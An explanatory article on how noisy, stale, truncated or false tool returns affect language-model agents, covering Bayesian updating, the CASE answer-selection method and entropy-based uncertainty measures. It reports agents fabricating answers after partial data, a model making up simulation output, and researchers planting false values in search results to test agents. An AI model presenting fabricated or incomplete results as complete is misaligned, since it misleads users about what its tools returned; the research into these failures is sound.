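# Noisy tool outputs and environment feedback as a source of uncertainty for language-model agents

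## Tool returns and the ways they can be wrong

A language-model agent works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until it has an answer. Most of its actions are calls to tools, such as a search engine, a company database, a program that runs code or a web page fetcher, and the result of a call is a tool return. The agent depends on tool returns for anything the model did not learn in training, and any of them can be missing, incomplete, out of date or false. This uncertainty about the tools is separate from uncertainty about the model, which has been studied more, and an agent can have a lot of one and almost none of the other.

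### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks which animal was the first to orbit the Earth. The agent writes a search query, and the search engine returns five results, each with a title, an address and some text. The texts name Laika, the dog that the Soviet Union launched in 1957. The software around the model adds the query and the results to the conversation, and the model reads all of it before choosing its next action. It could search again, but it has enough information, so it answers "Laika" and the loop ends.

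Longer jobs follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, documentation for developers building on its Claude models, describes an agent asked to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests, reads three failures, opens two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. A larger request can involve a chain of dozens of tool calls. The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a paper that interleaved written reasoning with actions. Reasoning steps don't affect the outside world, so only actions return observations.

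Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a test of shopping-related agents, write the loop in three expressions:

aₜ = A(q, hₜ, T)  oₜ = E(aₜ)  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

At step t, the agent A selects an action aₜ based on the user's query q, the history hₜ and the set of tools T. The environment E carries out the action and returns an observation oₜ. Appending aₜ and oₜ to hₜ gives the new history. This happens whether or not oₜ is correct, so a false observation also enters the history, and every later choice builds on it.

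Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a widely used guide from December 2024, recommends that agents gain "ground truth" from the environment at each step, and gives tool results and code execution as examples. This is mostly sound engineering advice, since a failing test is far better evidence about code than the model's own assessment. But a tool's return is ground truth only to the extent that the tool is working and the source it draws on is correct.

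A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from training alone, without a tool (the parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), all 14 models examined could name Laika, the first animal to orbit Earth, without searching. When the researchers altered the search results to name Albert II, a monkey that reached space in 1949 but never orbited, several of the models answered "Albert II". *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this kind of clash between training and the text given to the model a context-memory conflict. It distinguishes this from an intra-memory conflict, in which the training data contained contradictory versions of a fact and left the model unstable before it used any tool.

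### Five ways a return can be wrong

A tool fault occurs when a return is missing, incomplete, out of date or false, whatever the cause. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min, et al., 2024), an early study of the problem, sorts faults by whether the agent sent a bad request, the tool lacked information about its surroundings, or the tool itself erred. This helps an engineer who can inspect all three, but an agent in the middle of a task has only the return, so sorting faults by how they look is more useful to it.

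*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) provides some experimental support for this. Kraishan ran six models through multi-step tasks and introduced a single fault into each faulty run. Some calls timed out, some tools became unavailable, and some calls failed because a parameter had been renamed. These faults call for different responses, but agents treated the result as a problem at almost the same rate for each, between 91% and 92%. When the tool instead returned a wrong value of the right type and shape, the rate fell to 58.8%. Agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded, so 58.8% is still well above the background level. The rate depended on whether an error message came with the fault. Kraishan calls faults with an error message loud and silent faults, which come without one, quiet.

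The table gives examples for four common kinds of tool. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data from another.

| How the return looks | Search | API | Code execution | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | "Too many requests" | Refusal for lack of a login | A crash with an error trace | Page not accessible |
| Truncated or empty | No results for a person who exists | Half the rows of a sales table | A log that stops at a length limit | A long page without its last sections |
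| Stale | An old article with Olaf Scholz as German chancellor | Yesterday's stock level | A total from last month's data file | An old copy of a manual |
| Well-formed but false | Albert II as the first animal in orbit | "Blockchain" as the main interest of a football fan | 21 as the value of (2 + 3) × 5 | A wrong year for a treaty |
| Contradictory | Two results with different dates for one event | Two weather services, only one with rain | One test that passes, then fails, on the same code | A price in the text that differs from the price list |

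Explicit errors are the easiest to recognise, although the status code does not always show them. When a fetch fails, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* still returns status 200, the web's code for success, and puts the error in the body of the response. Monitoring software that counts bad status codes will miss the failure, but a model that reads the body has a fair chance of catching it. An error also gives the agent very little evidence about the question it was trying to answer. For example, a page's failure to load is not evidence about whether its contents were true.

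A truncated return is harder to handle because every value in it may be correct. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents real files and databases and cut some of the returns short. One agent reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000. It had added its rows correctly but had received only half of them, and the true total was $48,750. With the point of failure held fixed, agents asserted a wrong answer about twice as often after receiving partial data as after an outright refusal from the tool. An empty list can mean either that nothing matches the query or that the search failed.

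A stale return was true when the tool or its source produced it but no longer matches the world. A writer for the Japanese IT company Classmethod described a case in *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (July 2026). Claude told the writer that a new kind of table in the messaging service Slack was limited to 101 rows and 10,000 characters, but Slack's live documentation gave limits of 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude's link pointed to the correct page, and repeated attempts with different models produced the same old figures. The writer thought the tool had most likely used a cache, a stored copy that it reuses to save time, and Anthropic does warn developers that fetched content may lag behind the page. Staleness is hard to recognise from the return alone. Zhang and colleagues list it among their error types but left it out of their tests because,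 they argued, an agent would need earlier or dated evidence that it does not have.

Some returns are well-formed but were false from the start. In the football example from the table, Zhang and colleagues describe a user who mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. A profile tool labels the user's interest "local sports" until an update gives too much weight to one word and changes the label to "blockchain". The new label is valid and faintly plausible, and no error appears. Some of these faults take more knowledge to catch than others. Sun and colleagues built a broken calculator that returned 21, 205 or −25 when the correct answer was 25. Anyone who expects a positive number will notice that −25 is wrong, but catching 21 requires doing the calculation.

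An agent can't tell from the wording alone whether a tool return is stale or false. A search result that names Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor could be an old article or a fabrication. The distinction still matters because a date may be enough to reveal a stale return, while detecting a false one requires an independent check.

Unlike with all of these faults, an agent can detect contradictory returns only by comparing them, so it will never notice the problem if it makes just one call. The contradiction alone doesn't show which return is wrong, and sometimes neither is, as when two weather services took their readings at different hours.

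Any of these faults may be accidental or deliberate. Yang and colleagues planted false values in search results, using another language model to rewrite the results so that the values fitted the surrounding text. A careless editor or a hostile one could leave the same sentence on a page. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark ToolBench-X injects five types of tool hazard, point out in *Beyond Function Calling* that the agent cannot directly determine whether a field is stale, whether an error is temporary or whether a conflict stems from a corrupted source. Motive is harder still to infer, but it matters because an accident on one page is unlikely to recur on an unrelated page, while an attacker may have prepared several pages. The agent usually has to decide how far to believe a return without knowing how any fault in it arose.

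### Putting numbers on doubt

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely a claim is to be true. For example, a forecast might give rain tomorrow a probability of 0.8 and dry weather 0.2.

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and it is zero when one outcome is certain. It is calculated by multiplying each probability by its logarithm, adding the products and reversing the sign. With base-2 logarithms, the rain forecast has an entropy of 0.72 bits, fairly close to the maximum of 1 bit for two outcomes.

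The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of its negation. For an 80% chance of rain, that is the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.39. Zero means the claim and its negation are equally likely, and a negative value means the claim is less likely than not. The scale is convenient because the contributions of independent pieces of evidence can be added together.

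Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right, so it describes a set of answers rather than a single one. If a well-calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of a hundred claims, about 80 of them turn out to be true.

### Doubt about the model and doubt about the tool

An agent might have to decide whether a user's tomato plants can stay outdoors overnight. If the weather service returns a correct report, "min 1, 03Z", the model may still be unsure how to read it. The 1 could be Celsius or Fahrenheit, and 03Z means 03:00 UTC, which may or may not fall during the local night. This uncertainty comes entirely from how the model reads the report, and a model that read it better would not have it.

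In the other case, the tool returns "overnight low: 12 degrees Celsius" and the model understands it correctly, but the weather station's sensor has been stuck at 12 degrees since last week. A model that was better at reading tool returns would be just as confident in the wrong report, and the plants would still die.

*Tools in the Loop* (Lymperopoulos and Sarathy, 2025) has a separate term for each of these uncertainties: the entropy of the model's answer given the question and the tool's return, and the entropy of the tool's return given the call. If the rain forecaster from above passes on only its likelier outcome, "rain", a model asked ten times whether to take an umbrella will probably answer "yes" ten times. The measured entropy of its answers is then zero, which leaves out the forecaster's 0.72 bits. The method assumes that the tool's entropy is known, which is reasonable for a statistical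 classifier but much less so for a web page. Entropy also misses some faults. The frozen sensor returns 12 degrees every time, so the entropy of its readings is zero even though it is broken.

A confident answer may therefore reflect only the first kind of doubt. The model forms its confidence after reading the return and taking it as a premise. If it is in effect estimating how cold it will be given the report, high confidence is appropriate, but that confidence doesn't indicate whether the report is reliable.

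*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that search made a small model more confident in its wrong answers. On a standard set of factual questions, its average confidence when wrong was 0.879 without tools, 0.901 with a search tool, and 0.948 after training to use that tool. Running code had the opposite effect, and on one set of mathematics problems confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.971 to 0.890. The researchers attribute the difference to the noise in retrieved text and the firm feedback from program execution. It may also matter that broken programs often stop with an error message, whereas an irrelevant search result looks much like a relevant one. These results come from one model with three billion parameters, so it is unclear how far they extend to the far larger models now in use.

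According to the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), most uncertainty methods use the model's uncertainty to decide whether to call a tool, and do not address errors in what the tool returns.

### Over-trust and over-discounting

An agent over-trusts a return when it gives it more weight than its reliability warrants, and over-discounts it when it gives it less. The models that abandoned Laika for Albert II over-trusted a return. Across the search tests of Yang and colleagues, plausible false values reached the final answer about two times in three. *Task Matters* (2025) documents over-discounting in models instructed to follow a supplied text. They performed worse where the text contradicted their training, because they kept relying on parametric knowledge.

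Making an agent suspicious of every tool return reduces over-trust but can lower accuracy. Suppose a tool is right on 90 questions out of 100, the model on its own is right on 60, and their mistakes are independent. An agent that always believes the tool gets 90 right and over-trusts it on the other 10. An agent that ignores the tool answers 6 of those 10 correctly but gets 36 of the other 90 wrong. Its score drops to 60, and over-discounting replaces over-trust as the main source of errors.

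Always trusting the tool can also fail. If an update cuts the tool's accuracy to 30 in 100, the agent that always trusts it drops to 30 as well, while the agent that ignores it still gets 60. This can happen without a change in either agent's policy, and possibly without an error message.

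## How far one tool return should change the agent's belief

An agent will make avoidable mistakes if it always believes its tools or always ignores them. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief from evidence, determines how much a return should change the agent's belief in a claim. Applying the rule requires knowing how often the tool gives that return when the claim is true and how often it does so when the claim is false.

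### Bayes' rule for a fallible tool

Suppose an agent needs the year in which a bridge opened. From training, it gives 1883 a probability of 0.9 and 1887 a probability of 0.1. It runs a text-recognition tool on a photograph of the bridge's plaque, and the tool returns "1887". The tool returns "1887" with probability 0.8 when a plaque reads 1887, and with probability 0.02 when a plaque reads 1883, because a 3 rarely looks like a 7.

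Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each year (its probability before the return) by the probability of the return given that year. Dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1:

P(1887 given the return) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.08 / 0.098 ≈ 0.82

The agent should change its answer to 1887, with some doubt left over.

Suppose instead that the rival year is 1888 and the tool returns "1888". The priors are the same, and the tool still reads a true 1888 correctly with probability 0.8. But a worn 3 looks a lot like an 8, so the tool misreads 1883 as "1888" with probability 0.15. The probability of 1888 is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.135), or about 0.37. 1883 remains more likely, at about 0.63, so the agent should keep its answer.

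Both returns came from the same tool. Given a plaque that reads 1883, it returns the right year 80% of the time, "1888" 15% of the time, "1887" 2% of the time and something else in the remaining 3%. An agent that knew only the 80% figure would trust both returns equally, so it would trust one too much or the other too little. The agent needs to know which errors the tool tends to make as well as how often it is right.

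The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds after a return are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the return if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The agent's prior odds against the rival year are 9 to 1, so a return must have a likelihood ratio above 9 to make that year more likely than not. "1887" has a ratio of 0.8/0.02, or 40, and "1888" has a ratio of 0.8/0.15, or about 5.3. Log-odds are added instead of multiplied, so the rival starts at −2.20, and "1887" adds 3.69 while "1888" adds only 1.67.

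A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged. The stuck weather sensor has a ratio of 1 for anyone who knows about the fault, since it gives the same reading on warm and cold nights. Deliberate tampering also pushes the ratio towards 1, since someone who wants the agent to answer "1887" will plant that year whatever year is on the plaque. If the agent assigns a 10% chance to such tampering, the ratio for "1887" falls from 40 to about 7, and 1883 is again the more probable year, at 0.56.

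The word "reliability" blurs some of these distinctions. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, a philosophical study of how to respond to other people's degrees of belief, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) ask what it means to call a witness 80% reliable. It could mean that 80% of the witness's reports are true, or that the witness has an 80% chance of reporting a claim when it is true. Either figure may differ between a claim and its negation. The plaque reader has a 0.8 chance of reporting the correct year whichever of the two rival years is correct, but the share of its reports that are true is 0.82 for "1887" and 0.37 for "1888".

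### Where the probabilities come from

Current models can work out how far to update when they write out their reasoning. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, built worlds of eight fictional protein classes and six experiments, and gave models the prior and the exact probability distributions behind each experiment. Without written reasoning, every model they tried drifted away from Bayes' rule, ending with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an ideal Bayesian agent. With reasoning, recent open models came very close to the exact answer, and most of their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version that had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but, with no way to run one, made up the output. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

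But the researchers supplied the likelihoods, and search engines don't come with any. One way to get them is to keep records of past tool calls. *RSure-Agent* (2026), a paper on an agent that analyses satellite and aerial images, logged 10,795 tool calls on tasks with known answers and calculated a reliability score for each pairing of task type and tool configuration. Scoring each task type separately is useful because a tool that is good at judging whether an object is present may miss many when it has to count small, crowded ones. The paper discarded pairings with fewer than eight records and smoothed the remaining scores so that a short run of successes would not count as perfect reliability. But a single score per pairing can't show whether "1887" is more likely to be right than "1888". For that, the agent would need a record of which wrong values the tool returns and how often.

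Another option is to have the model rate the evidence. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the model gives each piece of evidence two separate scores from 0 to 10, one for how well it fits with the event happening and one for how well it fits with the event not happening. The system adds 0.5 to each score and takes the logarithm of their ratio. Scores of 8 and 1 give a likelihood ratio of 8.5/1.5, or about 5.7, and the highest possible ratio for a single piece of evidence is 21. Having the model estimate the log-ratio directly worked worse. The weights were inflated and often had the wrong sign, so that evidence for the event counted against it.

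Poor estimates of source reliability can remove the advantage of using Bayes' rule. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) includes a small simulation, without a language model, in which a program tracks one fact through a series of contradictory reports. When the program gave every report the same reliability, Bayesian updating scored 67.1, below the 73.5 of a rule that believed the latest report. When the reliabilities matched how trustworthy each source was, Bayesian updating scored 100 and the latest-report rule scored 74.3. A real agent will fall somewhere between these two cases because it never has the true reliabilities. *Position* (2026), which argues that the software coordinating AI agents should follow Bayes' rule, recommends shrinking the likelihoods when they are doubtful and accounting for correlated errors across tool calls.

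### How models weigh contrary evidence

Models tend to give contrary evidence too much weight. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. With two options, contrary advice should change an answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's own confidence, so an adviser with 50% accuracy, who is only guessing, should have no effect. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, changed its answer more than half the time unless its confidence was above 0.77. For advisers with 60% and 70% accuracy, the thresholds were 0.92 and 0.96.

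Across all levels of accuracy, the model's confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes after opposing advice, and about 1.1 times as far after supporting advice. The model changed its mind after opposing advice 85.0% of the time when its earlier answer was hidden, but only 39.2% of the time when that answer was visible. An agent that writes down an answer before calling a tool may therefore respond less to the tool's output than one that calls the tool first, even when the evidence is equally good.

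In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system for generating and testing scientific hypotheses, a model's stated belief no longer reflected its strong prior once experimental results were added to its prompt. The belief fell to 0.51, while combining the same prior and results by formula gave 0.74. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to the updates that Bayes' theorem requires. The reasoning models that Filbry and colleagues tested a year later fit that trend, although they were given explicit likelihoods.

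### A threshold for ignoring the tool

The researchers who built CASE, a program that chooses between a model's answers with and without tools, used a different account of belief revision to explain why tools sometimes make a model worse. In their account, the model has a belief P over the possible answers before the tool call, and the tool's evidence supports a belief Q. The revised belief R is a compromise between the two:

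R(a) = P(a)^(1−λ) × Q(a)^λ / Z

Here a is an answer, λ is the weight given to the tool, from 0 to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the tool has no effect on the model's belief, and at λ = 1 the belief comes entirely from the tool. Statisticians call this a logarithmic pool. The resulting belief minimizes the weighted sum of its distances from P and Q, where λ sets the weights and distance is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

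For the right answer against all the others, the formula turns into a weighted average of log-odds. If η is the log-odds of the right answer before the call, ν the log-odds that the tool's evidence supports, and ρ the log-odds afterwards, then:

ρ = (1 − λ)η + λν, which means that ρ − η = λ(ν − η)

The agent's belief moves a fraction λ of the way from η towards ν. If ν is usually lower than η, giving the tool weight will usually reduce the agent's belief in the right answer, even when the tool's output also supports that answer.

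The theorem scores a belief by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the belief gives to the right answer. This loss heavily penalizes confident wrong beliefs. If η is at least as high as the average value of ν, the expected loss is lowest at λ = 0, so the tool's return should get no weight. If η is lower, some positive weight reduces the loss. The proof uses the slope of the expected loss at λ = 0, which is (1 − p)(η − average ν), where p is the model's prior probability for the right answer. The loss is convex in λ, so if it doesn't fall at the start, it never falls later.

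Suppose a tool's evidence gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on nine questions out of ten and 0.05 on the tenth. The log-odds are 2.94 and −2.94, and their average over the ten questions is 2.36, which corresponds to a probability of 0.91. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 should give this tool some weight, but a model already at 0.95 should give it none.

An agent can't apply this rule directly, because η is the log-odds of the correct answer and can't be computed without knowing which answer is correct. Asked for the first animal in orbit, one model might give 0.95 to Laika, the correct answer, and another might give 0.95 to Albert II. By the theorem, the first should ignore a sound search engine's result and the second should use it, but both models are equally confident and neither can determine which case applies to it.

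The other difficulty is that pooling averages the signals, so the result can never be more confident than the strongest signal. Suppose two independent signals each support a claim at 0.8. Any pool of the two gives 0.8. From an even prior, Bayes' rule multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by odds of 4 to 1 to get 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of two people who watch a horse race and are each 0.8 confident that the same horse won. After comparing notes, both should become more confident.

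Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that averaging of this kind suits people who have the same information but interpret it differently, while multiplying suits people who each have information the others lack. A tool may return information the model may already have, or information that is new to it. If a search returns an encyclopedia article that was in the model's training data, agreement between the article and the model adds little. A thermometer reading from this morning is new information, and averaging it with the model's guess discards some of it.

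A confident model should become less confident when a reliable tool disagrees with it, even if it keeps its answer. Suppose a model is 0.95 sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and an independent tool is right 90% of the time whichever answer is true. By Bayes' rule, agreement raises the model's confidence to 0.99 and disagreement lowers it to 0.68. The model should keep its answer in both cases, but at 0.68 it has a good reason to check. An agent that gave the tool zero weight would stay at 0.95 and have no new reason to check.

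### Harmful flips on either side of the threshold

The CASE researchers tested the threshold on three open models, which answered multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks using Python and a Wikipedia search. Before and after each tool call, a probe made the model pick an option and recorded the model's probability for each one. Across 84,347 such pairs from the main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the average probability of the right answer rose by 17.2 percentage points, so the tools helped a lot overall.

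The expected support from a tool isn't observable, so the researchers estimated it by averaging the probability of the right answer after similar calls, leaving out the call in question. When the model's prior was above this estimate, 15.2% of calls flipped a right answer to a wrong one, compared with 0.5% when it was below. The other two models showed the same pattern, with 33.0% compared with 0.9% and 24.5% compared with 0.1%.

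The gap is smaller than it looks, for two reasons. In about 67,000 of the main model's pairs, the model gave the right answer a probability below 0.05 before the call, so its answer was already wrong and the call could not cause a harmful flip. Most of these pairs fall below the threshold, which keeps the rate there very low. The estimate of tool support is also based on what models believed after similar calls, so calls above the threshold belong, almost by definition, to groups in which tools tended to lower belief. Other ways of estimating the two quantities gave gaps in harmful flips of 6.1 to 11.1 points.

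A shuffle control gives a fairer comparison. The researchers kept each call's starting log-odds but shuffled the changes in log-odds among calls from the same benchmark and the same position in a run. If confident right answers fell only because of the overall spread of changes that tools produce, they would fall just as often in the shuffled data. Above the threshold, 15.3% of real calls lowered the right answer's probability from above 0.5 to below it, compared with 6.1% in the shuffled data. Question difficulty explains part of the gap. Among calls where the model started at 0.8 or higher, the rate was 16.3% in the real data, 5.5% after the ordinary shuffle, and 10.3% after a shuffle restricted to questions of similar difficulty. Neither chance nor difficulty accounts for the remaining gap of about 6 points.

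*ToolGate* (2026) reports a comparable figure for wrong tool outputs, using agents that answer questions about images. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before it received a wrong output, and it switched to a wrong answer afterwards in 43 of them (13.9%).

Even a correct tool result can lead a model to abandon the right answer. On one question, Qwen3-Coder gave the right option a probability of 0.99995 before calling Python. The program correctly calculated two binomial coefficients as 98,770 and confirmed that they were equal. The model then chose an option that contained only this number, although the right option combined it with another statement. Human auditors read 240 failed runs and found that some failures came from misreading correct results, and others from partial, irrelevant or contradictory results.

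### The same clue in different frames

The researchers tested whether models respond to the content of misleading evidence or to its presentation. They started with questions on which a tool call had changed a confident correct answer to a wrong one. Annotators condensed the misleading information from each run into one short false clue. The researchers then inserted the clue word for word into prompts that differed only in how they introduced it. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without the clue.

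The clue flipped 49.8% of answers on average across the three models when it was presented as a report from an external tool, and 19.1% with an added warning that tools can hallucinate or return incorrect numbers. A version of the tool prompt without any clue flipped only 2.0% of Qwen3-Coder's answers, so the prompt's wording alone was not enough to cause the higher rates. The researchers had selected cases where a tool had already done harm, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

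The flip rate was higher when the prompt described the clue as something the model's own earlier reasoning might have overlooked than when it attributed the clue to a tool. It averaged 69.2% with the overlooked-clue wording. For Qwen3.5-9B, it was 85.0%, compared with 20.5% for the tool version. It is reasonable to weigh a claim by its source, but a hint that the model has made a mistake is hardly better evidence than a tool's report.

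The effect of the warning is harder to interpret because every clue in the test was false. A model that discounted every clue would have done just as well, and the test had no true clues to show whether the warning made the model discount those too. A warning is also not always enough. *ToolGate* reports an experiment in which a tool falsely claimed that an object in an image was absent. The agent's belief that the object was there averaged 0.99 when the tool agreed with the image and 0.14 after the false claim. A sceptical prompt raised it only from 0.14 to 0.46.

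### The CASE controller

CASE, short for "conflict-aware asymmetric expansion", is the researchers' attempt to protect confident right answers without knowing which answers are right. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the question once without tools and once with them.
2. After each run, a probe records the probability the model gives to every option. CASE turns the entropy of these probabilities into a certainty score, which is 1 if the model puts everything on one option and 0 if it spreads its belief evenly.
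3. Each run votes for its answer with its certainty score as the weight.
4. If the two sides disagree, CASE orders another run from the side whose leading answer has less total weight. If they agree but the winning margin is small, it orders one from the side with the smaller margin.
5. It stops when both sides agree by a large enough margin, or when the side due for another run has used up its allowance, and returns the answer with the most weight.

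If each side gets one run, this reduces to picking the more certain of two answers. On a question with four options, a run that ends with 0.97 on one option and 0.01 on each of the others has a certainty of 0.88. A run split evenly between two options has a certainty of 0.5, so the first run's answer is picked.

In that simplest form, CASE was 3.8 percentage points more accurate, across 53,184 model-question pairs, than an existing method that weights each answer by the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be true. There was no measurable gain on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. CASE's advantage over a plain majority vote shrank with more runs. For Qwen3-Coder, it fell from 3.8 points with one run per side to 1.6 points with eight.

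The gain came from questions on which the two runs disagreed. In 42% to 45% of these cases both answers were wrong, so choosing between them could not help. When one answer was right, CASE picked it 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The existing method was a weak baseline, picking the right answer 36% to 53% of the time, no better than chance.

Certainty is an especially weak signal of correctness when the agent uses tools. Among wrong tool-assisted runs in which the tool's evidence contradicted the final answer or was irrelevant to it, 98.2% still ended with a probability of at least 0.8 on the wrong answer. A vote weighted by certainty can overturn these answers only if the run without tools was even more certain.

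## Separating the model's uncertainty from the tool's

CASE measures how certain a model is after it has read a tool's output, so its score leaves out doubt about whether the output was true. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy derived a formula with separate terms for the model's uncertainty and the tool's. The formula is useful when a tool reports well-calibrated probabilities, but few tools do. For the rest, developers have to estimate the tool's errors by other means, most of which fail to detect a tool that is consistently wrong.

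### The five terms

The formula covers an agent that makes one tool call before answering. The user's question is x, the call is a, the tool's output is z and the answer is y. One of the researchers' test questions describes a patient and asks which treatment is appropriate, given that patients with diabetes receive treatment 1 and patients without it receive treatment 2. The model copies the patient's measurements into a call, a classifier returns a diagnosis, and the model names a treatment.

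Each step has its own entropy:

- H(a | x) is the entropy of the call given the question. It is above zero if the model might write a different call when it reads the same question again.
- H(z | a) is the entropy of the tool's output given the call.
- H(y | z, x) is the entropy of the answer given the question and the tool's output.

These add up to the entropy of the whole run. But the user sees only the answer, and different runs can lead to the same answer. The formula therefore subtracts the uncertainty about the run that remains for someone who has seen the answer:

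H(y | x) = H(a | x) + H(z | a) + H(y | z, x) − H(a | x, y) − H(z | x, y, a)

The fourth term is what remains unknown about the call once the question and the answer are known. The fifth is what remains unknown about the tool's output once the call is known too. Both are called posterior terms because they describe the uncertainty that remains after the answer is known.

The derivation assumes that the call affects the answer only through the tool's output. This assumption fails if the model rereads its call, detects that it entered the wrong age and gives the diagnosis less weight. The derivation also assumes that the tool's own entropy, H(z | a), is known. Even when a classifier returns a probability for each label, the entropy reflects the chance of error only if those probabilities are calibrated.

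The posterior terms are the hard part to compute, because computing them exactly means summing probabilities over every call the model could have written, and there are far too many.

### Keeping only two terms

The researchers' solution, the strong tool approximation, drops three of the five terms:

H(y | x) ≈ H(y | z, x) + H(z | a)

It suits tasks that meet two conditions, neither of which requires the tool to be accurate. First, the answer must depend strongly on the tool's output, so that the question is very hard without the output and almost obvious with it, and the output is easy to infer from the answer. This makes the fifth term small. Second, the question must contain everything the model needs to write the call. Seeing the answer then reveals little more about the call, so the first and fourth terms nearly cancel.

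The approximation can be too high or too low. Dropping the fifth term raises it, because that term was subtracted, and dropping the two call terms lowers it when the answer depends on which call the model writes. For example, suppose a user asks whether tomato plants will survive the night in Springfield, and the model looks up Springfield, Illinois, half the time and Springfield, Missouri, the other half. If one forecast is certain frost and the other is certain warmth, the answer has one bit of entropy. The two-term sum is still zero, because each forecast is certain and the model reads both correctly.

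### A worked example in bits

Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to diabetes and 0.1 to no diabetes, and the model always writes the same call. The classifier's entropy is 0.469 bits. The model names the treatment that matches the diagnosis 98% of the time and the other treatment 2% of the time, which adds 0.141 bits. The approximation gives a total of 0.610 bits.

The exact value is easy to calculate here because there are only two answers. The probability of treatment 1 is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.884, and the entropy of a 0.884 to 0.116 split is 0.518 bits.

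The gap of about 0.09 bits is the fifth term. There are four possible runs but only two answers, and the sum counts runs that end in the same treatment as different outcomes. The agent can choose treatment 2 because the classifier returned "no diabetes" and the model followed it (probability 0.098), or because the classifier returned "diabetes" and the model didn't follow it (0.018). If all we see is treatment 2, there is a 16% chance that the model didn't follow the classifier.

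Answer entropy alone, which leaves out the classifier's doubt, is 0.141 bits, about a quarter of the exact value.

The sum is misleading when the model ignores the tool. If the model names treatment 1 whatever the classifier returns, the answer's entropy is zero, but the sum is still 0.469 bits. More dangerously, the sum can make an answer look strongly supported when the classifier contradicts it. If the classifier gives diabetes a probability of 0.99 but the model always names treatment 2, the sum is only 0.081 bits.

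### Tests on flowers, patients and Wikipedia

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested the approximation on questions built from two well-known datasets, on iris flowers and diabetes patients. For each dataset, they generated 150 synthetic examples and had GPT-4o write a question based on each example. They also replaced the class names with labels such as "flower type 1", so that the models would have to rely on the tool.

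The tool was a simulated classifier that picked a class at random on half the questions and gave the correct class a high probability on the other half. The researchers sampled ten answers per question from each of three small open models. They grouped the answers by meaning before calculating their entropy, so that different wordings of the same answer would not count as disagreement.

The researchers scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On the iris questions, the two-term sum scored 0.75 to 0.85 depending on the model, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for tool entropy alone and 0.62 to 0.67 for answer entropy alone. On the diabetes questions, the sum again scored highest for every model, though for Mistral 7B it beat tool entropy by only 0.001. The full formula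 did worse than the sum, probably because they had to estimate its posterior terms from just 30 examples.

A third test used yes-or-no questions and a search over Wikipedia passages, but the collection held the supporting passage for only half the questions. The researchers turned the similarity scores of the top five passages into probabilities and used their entropy as the tool's entropy. The sum scored 0.65 to 0.68, a smaller gain over the other measures. The first condition held less well because the models could answer some questions without the search, and answering from a passage often took further reasoning.

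These tests favour the method because the simulated classifier had high entropy exactly when it was guessing. A real classifier can be confidently wrong, and then both its entropy and the sum would be low.

### When the tool publishes no uncertainty

A developer can estimate a tool's success rate by sending it questions with known answers. Suppose a lookup service gets 18 out of 20 right. The standard method, which *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses as a baseline, treats each trial as independent and updates a prior over the success rate. If the prior makes every rate equally likely, the estimate is (18 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 0.86. If the service had instead answered two out of two correctly, the estimate would be only 0.75.

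According to the same work, independence fails when tasks are linked through memory or tool use. If a search service goes down for an hour, twenty failed calls in that hour are evidence of one outage. Counting them as twenty independent failures makes the service look less reliable than it is.

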